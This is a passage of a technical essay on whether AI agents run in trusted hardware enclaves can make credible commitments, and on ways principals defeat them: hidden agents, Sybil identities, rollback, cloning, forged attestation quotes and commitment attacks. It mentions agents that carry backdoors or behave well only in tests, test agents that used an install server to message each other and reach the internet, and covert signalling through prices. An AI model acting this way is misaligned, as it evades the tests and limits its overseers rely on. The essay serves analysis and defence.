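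If Bob's agent cooperates in all of 500 random test games, Alice can be 95% confident that it defects in fewer than 0.6% of games like those. The agent could still have a backdoor that the tests didn't trigger, or it could recognize tests and cooperate only in them. To make it harder for the agent to single out the real game, the enclave could place that game at a random position among 500 test games and cancel it if the agent defects in any test. An agent that can't tell the games apart and defects in only one would have a 1 in 501 chance of defecting in the real one. This protection requires that Bob be unable to mark the real game through an input he controls.

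### Policies small enough to check completely

If a policy is small, Alice can prove facts about its behavior instead of relying on tests. The toy policy from the discussion of hidden commitments computes a score of 5 + x₁ − 3x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the number of times she has cooperated and defected. In a ten-round game, only 55 combinations of these counts are possible, so she can check them all. If she never defects, the score is at least 5, and the policy cooperates at least half the time.

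Formal verification tools can prove properties of small neural networks without trying every input. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 hidden units. Later tools handle much larger image classifiers, but mainly to prove that small changes to a particular image don't alter the answer. Nothing comparable seems to exist for a language model that reads free text, and proving that such a model cooperates would first require a precise definition of cooperation.

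Bob can sometimes replace a large policy with a small one. If his agent sees only Alice's past moves in a ten-round game, there are 1,023 possible histories. He can query his language model beforehand for its probability of cooperating after each history, record the probabilities in a table, and load only the table into the enclave. Alice can read every entry, so Bob cannot hide a trigger in it. This works for a model of any size, but not for a game in which the agents negotiate in writing, because no table could list every possible message.

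### Limiting what the agent can do

In such a negotiation, Alice can limit her losses even if she can't predict what the agent will do. Suppose Bob's agent is selling her a component, and a small program in the enclave signs the model's offer only if the price is between $40 and $60. Alice only has to check that program, not the model's billions of weights, to know that she will never pay more than $60. She still doesn't know whether the model will offer her a lower price.

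A limit of this kind works only if the agent can't use a permitted action for another purpose. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to restrict its agents to a few tools, including an internal server for installing software. The agents first used that server to exchange messages, and later exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. Submitting a price gives an agent much less room for such misuse, although two agents could still encode messages to each other in the cents.

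## Whether an attested instance binds the principal who runs it

Even if Alice could predict every move of Bob's attested agent, that would not be enough to predict what Bob does. A quote proves that one cooperative instance exists, but it gives her no information about his other machines, his other agents, or what he does by hand.

### An agreement undone by a hidden agent

Suppose Alice and Bob draw water from the same reservoir, and each lets an attested CliqueBot control a pump. Pumping a little counts as cooperating and pumping a lot as defecting, with the usual payoffs. The measurements match, so both agents pump a little, and each principal should get 3.

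But Bob has another pump on the far shore, run by an agent he never mentioned. It takes as much extra water as a defection would, so he gets 5 and Alice gets 0. If the hidden pump costs 0.5 to run, he nets 4.5. Alice can do the same to him. The table shows the net payoffs, Alice's first, when both attested agents cooperate throughout.

| | Bob has no hidden pump | Bob has a hidden pump |
|---|---|---|
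| Alice has no hidden pump | 3, 3 | 0, 4.5 |
| Alice has a hidden pump | 4.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The principals are back in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A hidden pump earns Bob 1.5 more if Alice has none and 0.5 more if she has one, so both will install one and end up with 0.5 each, less than the 1 each would have received if the attested agents had openly defected. The agreement holds only if a hidden pump costs more than 2, which is what a lone defector gains before paying for the pump.

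Every quote in this example is genuine, and both agents do what Alice and Bob expected. Tennenholtz's model excludes the problem because the only moves in the game are those the submitted programs make.

### What economists know about delegates

Economists studied a similar problem with human agents. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the idea of delegation as commitment to Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960. If a player sends an agent with irreversible instructions to play X, the player is committed to X.

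How much this achieves depends on what the other side can see. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when players' contracts with their agents are common knowledge, every Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player relies on a threat he wouldn't carry out. This result is stronger than CliqueBot's, since mutual defection remains a possible equilibrium when principals submit programs. But it holds only if nobody changes a contract after the other side has seen it.

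In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asked whether a contract can commit the principal even if outsiders can't see it. He argued that such contracts don't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, terms that the principal includes only to motivate the agent or share risk can commit the agent as a side effect. A program needs no wage and doesn't avoid effort, so this exception gives Alice little reason to trust a program she can't see.

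A hidden contract can still matter in games where the players move in turn. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which Alice makes Bob either a low offer, worth 5 to her and 1 to him, or a high one, worth 1 to her and 5 to him. If he refuses, both get 0. Bob would accept the low offer, so Alice makes it. Now suppose Bob hires a lawyer to respond for him, and the lawyer gets paid only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. If Alice could read the contract, she would make the high offer.

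If Alice knows only that Bob has hired a lawyer, she prefers a low offer when she thinks the lawyer has more than a one-in-five chance of accepting it, since it earns her 5 if accepted. Koçkesen and Ok argue that she should offer high, because Bob would hardly pay for a lawyer who accepts what he would have accepted himself. Their argument requires that hiring be cheap enough and that Bob cannot change the contract once the game has started. If he could phone the lawyer after a low offer and promise the same fee for accepting, he would gain 1, so Alice would expect the call and offer low.

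Secret changes of this kind are the closest match to an attested agent whose principal makes other arrangements. In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) let principals announce contracts publicly and then renegotiate them in secret. The announcements can still commit the principals in some games, depending on how one agent's action changes the other's best response and how the opponent's action directly affects each principal. According to *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, contracts keep their strategic value in a duopoly if all renegotiation happens before the contracts become common knowledge. The two firms can then even maximize their joint profit.

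Attestation makes the instructions visible, and Bob can't renegotiate with a program that accepts no messages from him. But he can still replace, stop, or copy the program, or act alongside it.

### One principal with many names

Suppose the reservoir's managers divide 100 units of water equally among all attested agents. Alice runs one agent and Bob runs nine under different names. Even if every agent takes only its fair share, Bob gets 90 units and Alice gets 10. Bob can also use new names to escape a bad reputation.

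This is called a *Sybil attack*. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that strangers can do little about it without a central authority. Alice can demand that each identity commit computing resources, for example by solving a puzzle or storing a large file, but the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. If that participant owns one processor and Bob owns 50, Bob can pass for 50 people. Alice must also test everyone at the same time, because otherwise Bob can reuse his machines to present any number of identities.

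Letting accepted players vouch for newcomers gives attackers more ways to create false identities. If a newcomer needs five players to vouch for it, five dishonest players can admit as many false identities as they like. If the honest players don't coordinate their tests, even an attacker with no more resources than the weakest of them can gain multiple identities. With 100 honest players, he can present a different name to each group of five and end up with 20 identities.

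The full remedy is an authority that gives each principal one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls this the most commonly cited solution but points out that Douceur doesn't explain how the authority would ensure that nobody gets two. In practice, somebody has to check people manually or in person, which is slow and expensive. The authority must also discover and revoke stolen identities.

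Attestation offers a cheaper substitute if quotes identify the chip. Alice can then limit each processor to one agent, so Bob needs another processor for each additional name. Whether that deters him depends on how much an extra share of water is worth.

### Restarting, restoring and copying an agent

Bob also controls when the agent runs. If he sees its random choices before Alice does, he can restart it until he likes the result, just as he could redraw the random number for a hidden policy. Joint coin tossing prevents this if Alice refuses to repeat a draw that Bob interrupted. Without joint coin tossing, the agent should send each choice to Alice through the encrypted channel and reveal it to Bob only after she confirms receipt.

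An agent that must continue after a restart has to save its memory. In SGX, the enclave encrypts its state under a key that depends on the processor and the enclave's identity, which is called *sealing*, and gives the file to the host to store. Bob can't read or alter the file, but he can keep old versions and give one back to the agent in a *rollback attack*. If the agent has used 80 units of its seasonal quota of 100 units of water, he can give it last month's file, in which the quota is still full. *Chimera* (2026) describes the same problem in a group of voting servers, where a server rolled back after voting may vote again.

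The standard defense is a *monotonic counter*, a number stored in hardware that can only increase. Each time the agent draws water, it raises the counter and seals the new value in a file with its remaining quota. If the counter is at 12 when the agent restarts but the file contains 7, the file is old and the agent does not run.

Good counters are hard to find on servers. *CRISP* (2024) reports that SGX counters were too slow and limited to be practical, and that TPM counters are slow and wear out. It favors the counters built into some flash memory, which last longer. According to *CVM-Store* (2026), protected virtual machines have no counters of their own, so they rely on a trusted party outside the virtual machine, such as an SGX enclave on the same server or a remote service. Hardware counters also stay behind when an agent moves to another server. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through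 Verifiable State Management* (2025) therefore describes transferring the counter's value with the rest of the state, and ending the process if the destination doesn't load it correctly.

*CVM-Store* saves time by confirming changes in batches, so a host can undo any changes the trusted party hasn't yet confirmed, up to one batch in the safer mode and two in the faster one. A game-playing agent should wait for confirmation before it releases a move. Otherwise, Bob could undo the agent's memory of the move after Alice has acted on it.

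A counter doesn't stop Bob from starting two copies of the agent at the same moment from the newest file. The counter matches for both, so each draws the remaining 20 units before either saves its new state. Hardware keeps him from copying an enclave's live memory or opening a sealed file on another machine, but SGX doesn't stop him from starting the same program twice on one machine. Intel acknowledges that it has no mechanism to tell such copies apart.

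*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 proposals that use SGX and found 14 vulnerable to copying. Three of the 14 used counters and were safe against rollback. Another seven saved no state, so there was nothing to roll back. Five of those seven were databases, and a host could still show different users different versions of the same data. The other two were designed to hide who sent a request, and splitting users across several copies leaves each user fewer others to hide among. Proof of Luck, one of the designs safe against copying, claims every counter on the machine when it starts, which leaves none for a copy or any other program.

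*No Forking Way* (Briongos, Soriente and colleagues, 2023) lets copies on the same machine detect each other. Each copy repeatedly fills a particular part of the processor's cache and times how long the data takes to read back. If another copy is running, it uses the same part and pushes the data out, which slows the reads. In tests, detection reached an F1 score of up to 0.999 (1 would mean no missed copies and no false alarms) and reduced performance by at most 4%. The method can't detect a copy on Bob's other server.

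For that, the players need a record outside Bob's control. Eleven of the 72 proposals rely on a trusted third party, and nine of those use a distributed ledger. ROTE, a system that many designers cite, spreads the record over enclaves on several machines. But an attacker could split the group of enclaves during setup, so ROTE needs a trusted administrator at that stage. Its successor, Narrator, uses a blockchain for the same purpose.

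In the reservoir game, the simplest outside record is a meter at the valve. If the valve subtracts each draw from the quota of the key that signed for it, two copies sharing a key can't draw more in total than one could, and restarting a copy from an old file doesn't restore the quota it has used.

### Stopping the agent

Suppose Alice ships Bob a component on Monday, and his agent has promised to pay her $50 on Friday. Bob switches off the agent's server on Thursday. The agent never breaks its promise, but Alice doesn't get paid.

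If the agent ran on several machines with different owners, Bob could not stop it by himself. But those copies would need the same keys and memory, so they would need an agreed way to prevent any two from making conflicting moves. Defending an agent against being stopped therefore tends to make it harder to defend against being copied.

It is better to arrange the deal so that the agent's silence doesn't help Bob. Before Alice ships anything, the agent can put the $50 into a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds and pays out money. The contract pays her when the carrier signs for the delivery. By Thursday, Bob has nothing to gain from switching the agent off. This doesn't work for a promise to do something only the agent can do, such as operate a machine every day for a year.

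### An update that inherits the keys

SGX lets an enclave seal its state to either its exact measurement or its developer's identity. If it seals to the developer, any program from that developer on the same machine can open the sealed state. That is convenient for patches, but if Bob is the developer, he can sign a version 2 that opens version 1's state, takes over its private key, and defects. Alice recognizes the key from version 1's quote, so she doesn't suspect that the program has changed.

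She can avoid this by accepting only agents whose source code shows that they seal their keys to the exact measurement. She should also ask for a fresh quote before each important move. The disadvantage of sealing keys this way is that a security patch cuts the agent off from its own memory and keys, and any money those keys control is lost.

Exact sealing also leaves old versions usable. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes an attacker who reinstalls an outdated program with a known flaw to reach the data sealed under it. The paper's system, Keyfort, counters this by tracking the latest approved version, and it requires newer versions to go through an update procedure that preserves the state.

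Such a procedure could let version 1 hand over its key only after Alice and Bob have both signed the measurement of version 2. If Alice might refuse out of spite, a waiting period could replace her signature. Version 1 would publish the new measurement and hand over the key 30 days later, giving her time to read the new code and withdraw.

### Giving the agent sole control of the asset

All these precautions protect Alice from misuse of the attested agent, but none of them deals with the hidden pump. For that, the agent needs exclusive control of whatever is at stake:

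1. The agent generates a key pair inside its enclave, and the private key never leaves it.
2. The owner of the asset arranges for it to obey only that key. For money on a blockchain, he transfers it to the key's address. For the reservoir, the managers fit a valve that opens only for a valid signature.
3. The agent puts the public key into its quote.
4. Alice checks the quote and the code, then confirms that the asset really obeys this key and no other.

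Bob can now run as many other agents as he likes, but none of them can open the valve, so Alice no longer has to know about them. The protection covers only the valves on the list, so an unguarded pipe on the far shore would let Bob bypass it. It also fails if he extracts the key from the hardware.

It is easy to show that an enclave has exclusive control of a key that has never existed outside it. This is harder to show for an account that a person has already used, because people cannot prove that they have forgotten a password.

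### The agent that owned a social media account

In 2024, a group from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project of the blockchain research organization Flashbots, launched an agent called TEE_HEE. It posted on X (formerly Twitter) and held a key to an Ethereum address. The group wanted to prove that no person was writing the posts. The launch was on October 29, according to *truth of AI Agent*, a page by Phala, the company whose software framework the agent used.

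Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how the enclave, a protected virtual machine on Intel TDX, took over the account. The developers gave it the passwords for an email account and an X account. The enclave then operated a web browser itself to remove the ways they could have got back in.

| Way back into the account | What the enclave did |
|---|---|
| The old X password | Replaced it with one generated inside the enclave |
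| A password reset by email | Linked an email account that had no recovery options and changed that password too |
| A password reset by phone | Deleted the phone number |
| Apps with permission to post | Disconnected them |
| Browsers still logged in | Ended all sessions |

Immediately after resetting the password, the program requested a quote with the account's name in the data field. Anyone who reads the source code can see that the program requests this quote only after the takeover, so a quote with the right measurement and this name is evidence that the takeover succeeded. The virtual machine had no administrator login, so the developers could stop it but not look inside or change it.

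The developers and two companies could still override the agent. The developers could cut the power, since it ran on one machine. They had also programmed it to print the passwords after seven days, so that they could recover the account or pass it on. Anyone who read the code could learn this, but someone who saw only the quote on the eighth day might have believed that the agent still had sole control. X could have suspended the account or given it to somebody else, and the email provider could have let someone into the mailbox. The attestation covered neither company's systems.

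The enclave also didn't contain the language model. It held the account, the agent's memory, and the program that ran the agent, but it sent prompts to an outside service, OpenRouter, which the developers explicitly trusted to answer faithfully. Anybody who could alter those answers could decide what the agent posted. The experiment gave good evidence that the developers couldn't post from the account themselves, but much weaker evidence that a particular model wrote the posts.

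In an earlier Teleport experiment, described in *TEE-enabled Social Games*, volunteers let an enclave post a single message from their own accounts. They kept their passwords, so they could withdraw permission in X's settings and delete the message. Without a takeover, the arrangement limits what the enclave can do to the user, but it doesn't restrict the user as Alice needs.

Nous Research claims that only trusted hardware, not secure multiparty computation or zero-knowledge proofs, can give an agent exclusive ownership. But *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) says multiparty computation could do it in principle, though less practically. Several organizations would each hold part of the key and sign only what the program allows. Alice would then have to trust them not to conspire with Bob, instead of trusting a chip.

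### Who stands behind a key

Austgen and colleagues also show that exclusive control can work against Alice. Their wallet software holds a private key in an enclave and lets the key's owner rent out, share or divide the right to use it. The enclave enforces the terms, so the parties don't have to trust each other, and nothing on the blockchain reveals the arrangement.

One application is buying votes. A buyer wants to be sure that the seller can't cast a different vote after being paid. An enclave can prevent this by holding the seller's voting key and following the buyer's instructions. It then binds a principal, the seller, to an agreement that undermines the election.

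Alice could face the same trick when she relies on Bob's good reputation. Bob could rent his well-known key to Carol for an afternoon, and Alice would cooperate with someone she has never dealt with. Checking the wallet's rules may not reveal this, because if Bob keeps his wallet login key inside another enclave, he can rent out his access without the wallet detecting it.

The countermeasure is a proof of *complete knowledge*, which shows that a single party knows a private key directly and can use it without restrictions. Alice therefore needs proof that Bob himself can't use the key that controls the asset, but can use the key that identifies him.

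### Deposits

If the players can't tie the asset to one key, they can make a breach expensive. *CrudiTEE* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a design for a cryptocurrency wallet whose operator might attack its own enclaves. The operator deposits money in a smart contract. If a customer reports a signature as unauthorized, the operator must produce her signed authorization within a set time, or the contract automatically compensates her. The operator also loses money for refusing legitimate requests.

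The contract can settle such a dispute because the evidence is all digital signatures. It could also penalize Bob if his agent's key signed two conflicting moves, since anyone who has both can submit them. It couldn't detect a hidden pump, so an inspector would have to find it and sign a report, and both players would have to accept the inspector's judgment.

As with spot checks of moves, the deposit must be larger when discovery is less likely. If a pump earns Bob 1.5 and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it, the deposit must be more than 15.

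Rewards can make people more likely to report a problem. Zhou and colleagues split the wallet's key into shares held in different enclaves and pay outsiders who prove that they have stolen one. In their example, each of three shares costs $0.80 to steal and sells for $1, so a thief who steals and sells all three makes $0.60. A flat reward of $1.41 gives him $0.61 for handing in the first share, so he stops there and the operator learns of the weakness. Paying $1.01 per share would encourage him to steal all three before reporting. A flat reward for the first proof of a hidden pump would similarly encourage Bob's employees to report it early.

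### Proving that nothing else is running

Bob could try to rule out hidden agents by accounting for everything his hardware does. Several 2025 proposals for verifying international agreements on AI take this approach, usually to show that nobody is secretly training a large model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a developer who presents verified records of every workload in its data centers. If these workloads use the data centers' full capacity and none is part of a forbidden training run, no capacity was left for such a run.

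*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows the records to be incomplete as long as the unverified remainder is too small for a violation. Suppose Bob has 1,000 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and he can account for 98% of them. That leaves 14,400 chip-hours unaccounted for. If a forbidden training run takes 100,000 chip-hours, he can't have completed one in that month alone. But if the same share goes unaccounted for every month, the total would be enough after seven months.

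The principal may also be able to hide work inside a verified workload. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the task requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a developer could use this gap for illicit computation.

This method is much less useful against a hidden agent than against a hidden training run. An agent that chooses one move may need a single chip for a minute, and a program that switches on a pump could run on an old phone. To rule one out, Bob would have to account for what every device he owns is doing at practically every second.

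Alice could instead fill the memory of Bob's server to leave no room for another program. Douceur proposed a test of this kind to tell identities apart. The challenger sends each one a large amount of random data, which can't be compressed, and later asks for small excerpts. To adapt the test to one server with 1,000 gigabytes of memory, of which the agent needs 150, Alice would fill the other 850. If Bob deletes a tenth of her data to make room for a hidden program, each random excerpt has a 10% chance of exposing him, and 50 excerpts catch him with a probability of 99.5%. If the hidden program needs only one megabyte, each excerpt has about a 1 in 850,000 chance of exposing him.

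Bob could also move the missing data to a disk and fetch it when Alice asks. To catch him, she would have to notice the delay, which is hard over the internet because a fast disk responds in a fraction of a millisecond. The test also has to cover all his machines at once, or he could move the hidden program to one she isn't testing. Douceur points out that a machine whose storage is full of test data can do little other work, although the data could be something useful, such as encrypted backups.

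Both methods assume that Alice knows how many machines Bob has. Bob can prove that an agent exists with one quote from one machine at one moment, but to prove that no other agent exists, he needs evidence about every machine he could use for as long as the agreement lasts, including rented servers and his friends' servers. He can hide a machine without forging a quote, because Alice never sends it a challenge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar attack inside a single cluster, in which the owner mixes chips that report their workloads with chips that don't.

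The count of Bob's computers therefore has to come from a source other than his attestations, such as a chip maker's sales records or inspectors who walk through his buildings. That may be feasible for two governments and large data centers full of specialized chips, but it isn't for two strangers and a reservoir. Even a perfect count wouldn't include a pump that Bob switches on by hand.

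## How reliable the evidence must be for cooperation to pay

Alice may be able to cooperate even though she can't rule out forged attestation quotes. Whether she should depends on how common forgeries are and how much it costs to make one.

Suppose Alice meets a series of strangers, each of whom shows a valid-looking quote for CliqueBot. Principals whose programs always defect forged a share q of the quotes. If Alice accepts the quotes and runs CliqueBot herself, she gets 3 from each honest opponent and 0 from each forger, so she averages 3(1 − q). If she refuses and always defects, the genuine CliqueBots defect too, so she gets 1 every time. Accepting gives her a higher average if 3(1 − q) > 1, or q < 2/3.

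This limit depends heavily on how much Alice loses when she is cheated. If being cheated left her with −20 instead of 0, q would have to be below 2/23, or about 9%. The share of valid-looking quotes that are forged can also be higher than the share of principals who forge them. If 10 of 100 principals forge quotes and only 20 of the other 90 own the right hardware, a third of the valid-looking quotes are forgeries.

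If Bob forges a quote, he gets 5 against honest opponents and 1 against other forgers, and forging reduces his payoff by c in each game. His average payoff is then 5(1 − q) + q − c. If he is honest, his average is 3(1 − q). Honesty is at least as good as forging if c is at least 2 − q.

Bob's condition is the stricter test because it determines what happens to q. When nobody forges quotes, Alice has good reason to accept them. But if forging costs only 1 per game, every principal gains by forging, so q rises past 2/3. Honest players then stop accepting quotes, and the forgers have nobody to cheat. If forging costs c, with c between 4/3 and 2, q rises only to 2 − c, where forging no longer gives an advantage.

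| Cost of forging per game | Share of quotes that end up forged | Honest player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0% | 3 |
| 1.8 | 20% | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Below 4/3 | Cooperation collapses | 1 |

The table assumes that all principals cheat whenever they would gain from it. Some people wouldn't cheat, which would keep q lower, but Alice can't count on that with strangers.

### Spreading the cost of an attack over many games

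Most of the cost of forging is fixed, because Bob can reuse his equipment and skills. If the equipment costs 1,000 payoff units and q is near 0, he gains 2 units per game and recovers the cost after 500 games. At one game a minute, that takes less than nine hours. If a payoff unit is worth a dollar, 1,000 units would cover the parts for any of the memory attacks described earlier.

Revocation shortens the time Bob has to recover his money. If each forged game has a probability d of leading the manufacturer to revoke his key, the key lasts 1/d games on average and earns him 2/d. One key therefore covers the equipment's cost only if d is below 0.2%. But Bob can reuse the equipment to attack another processor. If a new processor costs him 100 units, a key has to last only 50 games to be worth stealing, and d must be at least 2% to stop him from continuing.

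Forgeries of CliqueBot are easier to discover than most. A genuine copy defects only if a check fails or a message doesn't arrive, so Alice can report Bob's quote together with his signed "defect". He can claim that her quote never reached him, but that excuse becomes hard to believe after 50 reports about the same chip. If the quote is for a language model that sometimes defects anyway, a single defection is much weaker evidence of forgery.

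If each identity may play only 100 games, Bob gains at most 200 per identity and needs at least five identities to recover 1,000. The limit therefore works only if new identities are hard to get. Sun and colleagues consider identity checks impractical here because software agents are more prone to Sybil attacks than people are.

Capping the stakes reduces what he gains from each game. If all payoffs are cut to a tenth, he needs 5,000 games instead of 500 to pay for the equipment, although honest players also gain only a tenth as much from cooperating. If each identity is also limited to 100 games, he needs 50 identities. Without a cap, he could pay for the equipment with one game at 500 times the usual stakes.

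### How valuable a secret an enclave can protect

A similar calculation appears in work on selling inventions. An inventor has to show her idea to sell it, but a buyer who has seen it can use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides send AI agents into an enclave, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents negotiate. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise it deletes everything.

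Suppose an invention is worth $10 million with the buyer's investment but only $4 million to the inventor alone. Without protection, she reveals nothing and keeps the $4 million. In the model, the agents split the $6 million gain equally, so the buyer pays $7 million and each side is $3 million better off.

The model allows for enclaves whose providers might break into them. The parties split the secret among several providers so that any k of them can reconstruct it. If k providers conspire, they share the secret's value V, and each pays a penalty C if somebody detects them, which happens with probability p. Conspiring doesn't pay if

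(1 − p) × V/k ≤ p × C.

In the paper's example, any three of five providers can reconstruct the secret. The chance of detecting a single breach is 0.5%. Stephenson and colleagues assume that larger conspiracies attract extra attention, which raises the chance of detection for three providers to 4.4%. Three providers then have no reason to conspire over a secret worth up to 13.8% of the penalty, which is the loss of a provider's share of the confidential computing business. They put the penalty at $7.5 billion, so the limit is about $1 billion.

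They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is very sensitive to them. If a conspiracy attracts no extra attention, the limit drops to about $340 million. With a single provider, it is about $38 million.

For more valuable inventions, the inventor in the model reveals only as much as the enclaves can protect, which is another way to cap the stakes. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) summarizes this threshold in its instructions to a language model that negotiates for the seller.

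The billion-dollar limit doesn't apply to an enclave on Bob's own server, because he has no cloud business to lose. If he has only a $1,000 deposit at risk and a 10% chance of being caught, then by the same formula the enclave can protect a secret worth up to $111. Stephenson and colleagues also recommend extra protection against physical access.

The agents can make mistakes too. Suppose inventions are worth anything up to $1 million, and the seller should get 60% of the value. If the buyer's agent can't spend more than $600,000, the buyer still gains on average until the agent's pricing errors reach $600,000 in either direction. Without the cap, the gain disappears at $400,000. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that such limits preserve most of the benefits, but in this calculation the seller's agent rejects every underpayment, so half of all deals fail however small the errors are. When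 errors are small, the buyer could avoid most of these failures by offering slightly more.

### Does a little noise destroy commitment?

Honest players can also misread evidence. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in observing a first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. If this were true of attested programs, near-perfect evidence might be no more useful than no evidence.

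*An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) uses a game in which a leader chooses how much to produce and a follower then responds. The payoffs are as follows, with the leader's listed first.

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader produces a moderate amount | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

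If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader produces a lot, the follower produces little, and the leader gets 2. Suppose instead that the follower misreads the choice 1% of the time. In an equilibrium without randomizing, he already knows what the leader will do, so he dismisses any contrary signal as an error. If he expects the leader to produce a lot, he will produce little whatever he sees, so the leader can switch to a moderate amount and get 3. The only such equilibrium left is for both to produce a moderate amount, which gives the leader 1.

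Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this depends on excluding random choices. In a mixed equilibrium of the example, the leader produces a lot 99% of the time. A signal showing a moderate amount is then equally likely to be right or wrong, so the follower is willing to randomize and responds to it by producing little 49% of the time. The leader earns about 1.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the argument to more players. Except with special payoffs, at least one outcome that rational players could reach without noise can still be approximately reached with a little noise.

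It is less clear which equilibrium players would reach. Oechssler and Schlag tested several models of learning and found that most can lead to the outcome in which commitment has no value. In one class of models, players almost always reach that outcome if the noise is 1% and the population is larger than 100.

People did better in an experiment reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998). Twenty students played five rounds as leaders in each version of a similar game. The number who chose the committed move rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last with 1% noise, and from 7 to 14 with 10% noise.

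Neither result carries over directly to CliqueBot. Bagwell's follower can ignore his signal because nobody observes how he responds to it. CliqueBot's attestation quote identifies its code, including how it responds to evidence. If Alice replaced CliqueBot with a program that ignored the evidence, Bob's copy would normally detect the change and defect.

Suppose each CliqueBot has an independent probability e of misjudging whether the other program matches its own. Two CliqueBots playing each other then average 3 − e − e² each. A program that always defects gets 5 when CliqueBot misjudges it and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4e. Against a CliqueBot, another CliqueBot therefore does better than the defector as long as e is below about 37%, and neither principal has to randomize. When e is 1%, the CliqueBot averages 2.99 and the defector averages 1.04.

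This tolerance requires every change of program to be equally easy to see. In Oesterheld and colleagues' similarity example, a small change in a policy was only slightly more visible than no change, so noise ruled out full cooperation with the same payoffs. Bagwell's problem can also return if Alice decides whether to check each quote. If she were sure the quotes were all genuine, she would have no reason to spend resources checking them, and Bob could then start forging them.

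Other models suggest that cooperation usually declines gradually as evidence gets worse. *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* finds that when players recognize each other's behavior imperfectly, more accurate information leads to more efficient outcomes. In a model by Engseld and Bergh (2005), players get a noisy signal of others' willingness to cooperate, and some cooperation survives unless the noise is too great.

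Repetition can make up for poor evidence. *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2015) shows that even weak signals about an opponent's intentions can support a wide range of outcomes when the players meet repeatedly. Block obtains a similar result when only some players receive useful signals, if they can exchange public messages. He also applies the theory to games played through computer programs.

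### Threats and races to commit

Reliable evidence makes a threat as believable as a promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that conditional commitments can support both.

Suppose Alice and Bob have to divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. Bob shows Alice a quote for a program that he can't change and that rejects any offer below $80. If the quote is genuine, Alice's best reply is to take $20. If it is forged, Bob can still back down, and she would get $50 by insisting on an equal split. If the probability of forgery is q, insisting earns her $50q on average, so she should take the $20 if q is below 40%. At q = 50%, she would insist and average $25. If better hardware cut q to 10%, she would take the $20 and be worse off.

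Alice might want to attest to the same demand before Bob does. If both commit at once, their demands are incompatible and neither gets anything. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) shows that giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to making that player a *Stackelberg leader*, who commits before the others respond. If two players can deploy contracts, the first can make its moves depend on the second's commitment.

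An agent that commits early also gives up the chance to learn what the other side has done. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, study this choice between committing early, which forces the opponent to respond, and waiting to choose the best reply. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete for the leader's position, for example by flooding the network so that other agents' commitments never reach the mediator.

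### Contracts that attack other contracts

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, study what happens when players in one smart contract deploy further contracts, called side contracts, to act for them. They compare this with ransomware, which carries out a threat unless the victim pays. They examine two published contracts for buying goods online that have mostly the same purpose. In one, the seller can use a side contract to force a buyer who has received the goods to reject the delivery and lose the deposit. The other resists this attack.

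Landis and Schwartzbach's *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023) describes how buyers can use such commitments against a seller. Suppose two identical items are for sale, and three buyers value an item at $60, $100 and $110. The two highest bidders each win one item and pay their own bids. Normally the second and third buyers each bid just over $60 and gain about $40 and $50, and the seller receives about $120.

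The third buyer instead deploys a contract that bids two cents if both of the others commit to bidding one cent. If they refuse, it bids the usual amount, just over $60. If they comply, the third buyer wins one item, and the other two have equal chances of winning the second.

| Buyer's value | Gain in the normal auction | Average gain with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0 | About $30 |
| $100 | About $40 | About $50 |
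| $110 | About $50 | About $110 |

All three buyers prefer the contract, and the seller receives three cents. The buyers gain about $100 between them and the seller loses about $120. The $20 difference is lost because the buyer who values an item at $60 sometimes gets it instead of the one who values it at $100.

The attack fails if the buyers' values are too far apart. If the lowest value were $40, the second buyer would gain $60 in the normal auction and would refuse the lottery. In larger auctions, the attacker can win over such buyers by promising them free items. If values are uniformly distributed, the attack works with very high probability as long as buyers outnumber items by less than about 53%. It also applies to Ethereum's auction for space in the next block of transactions, although buyers there still pay a base fee.

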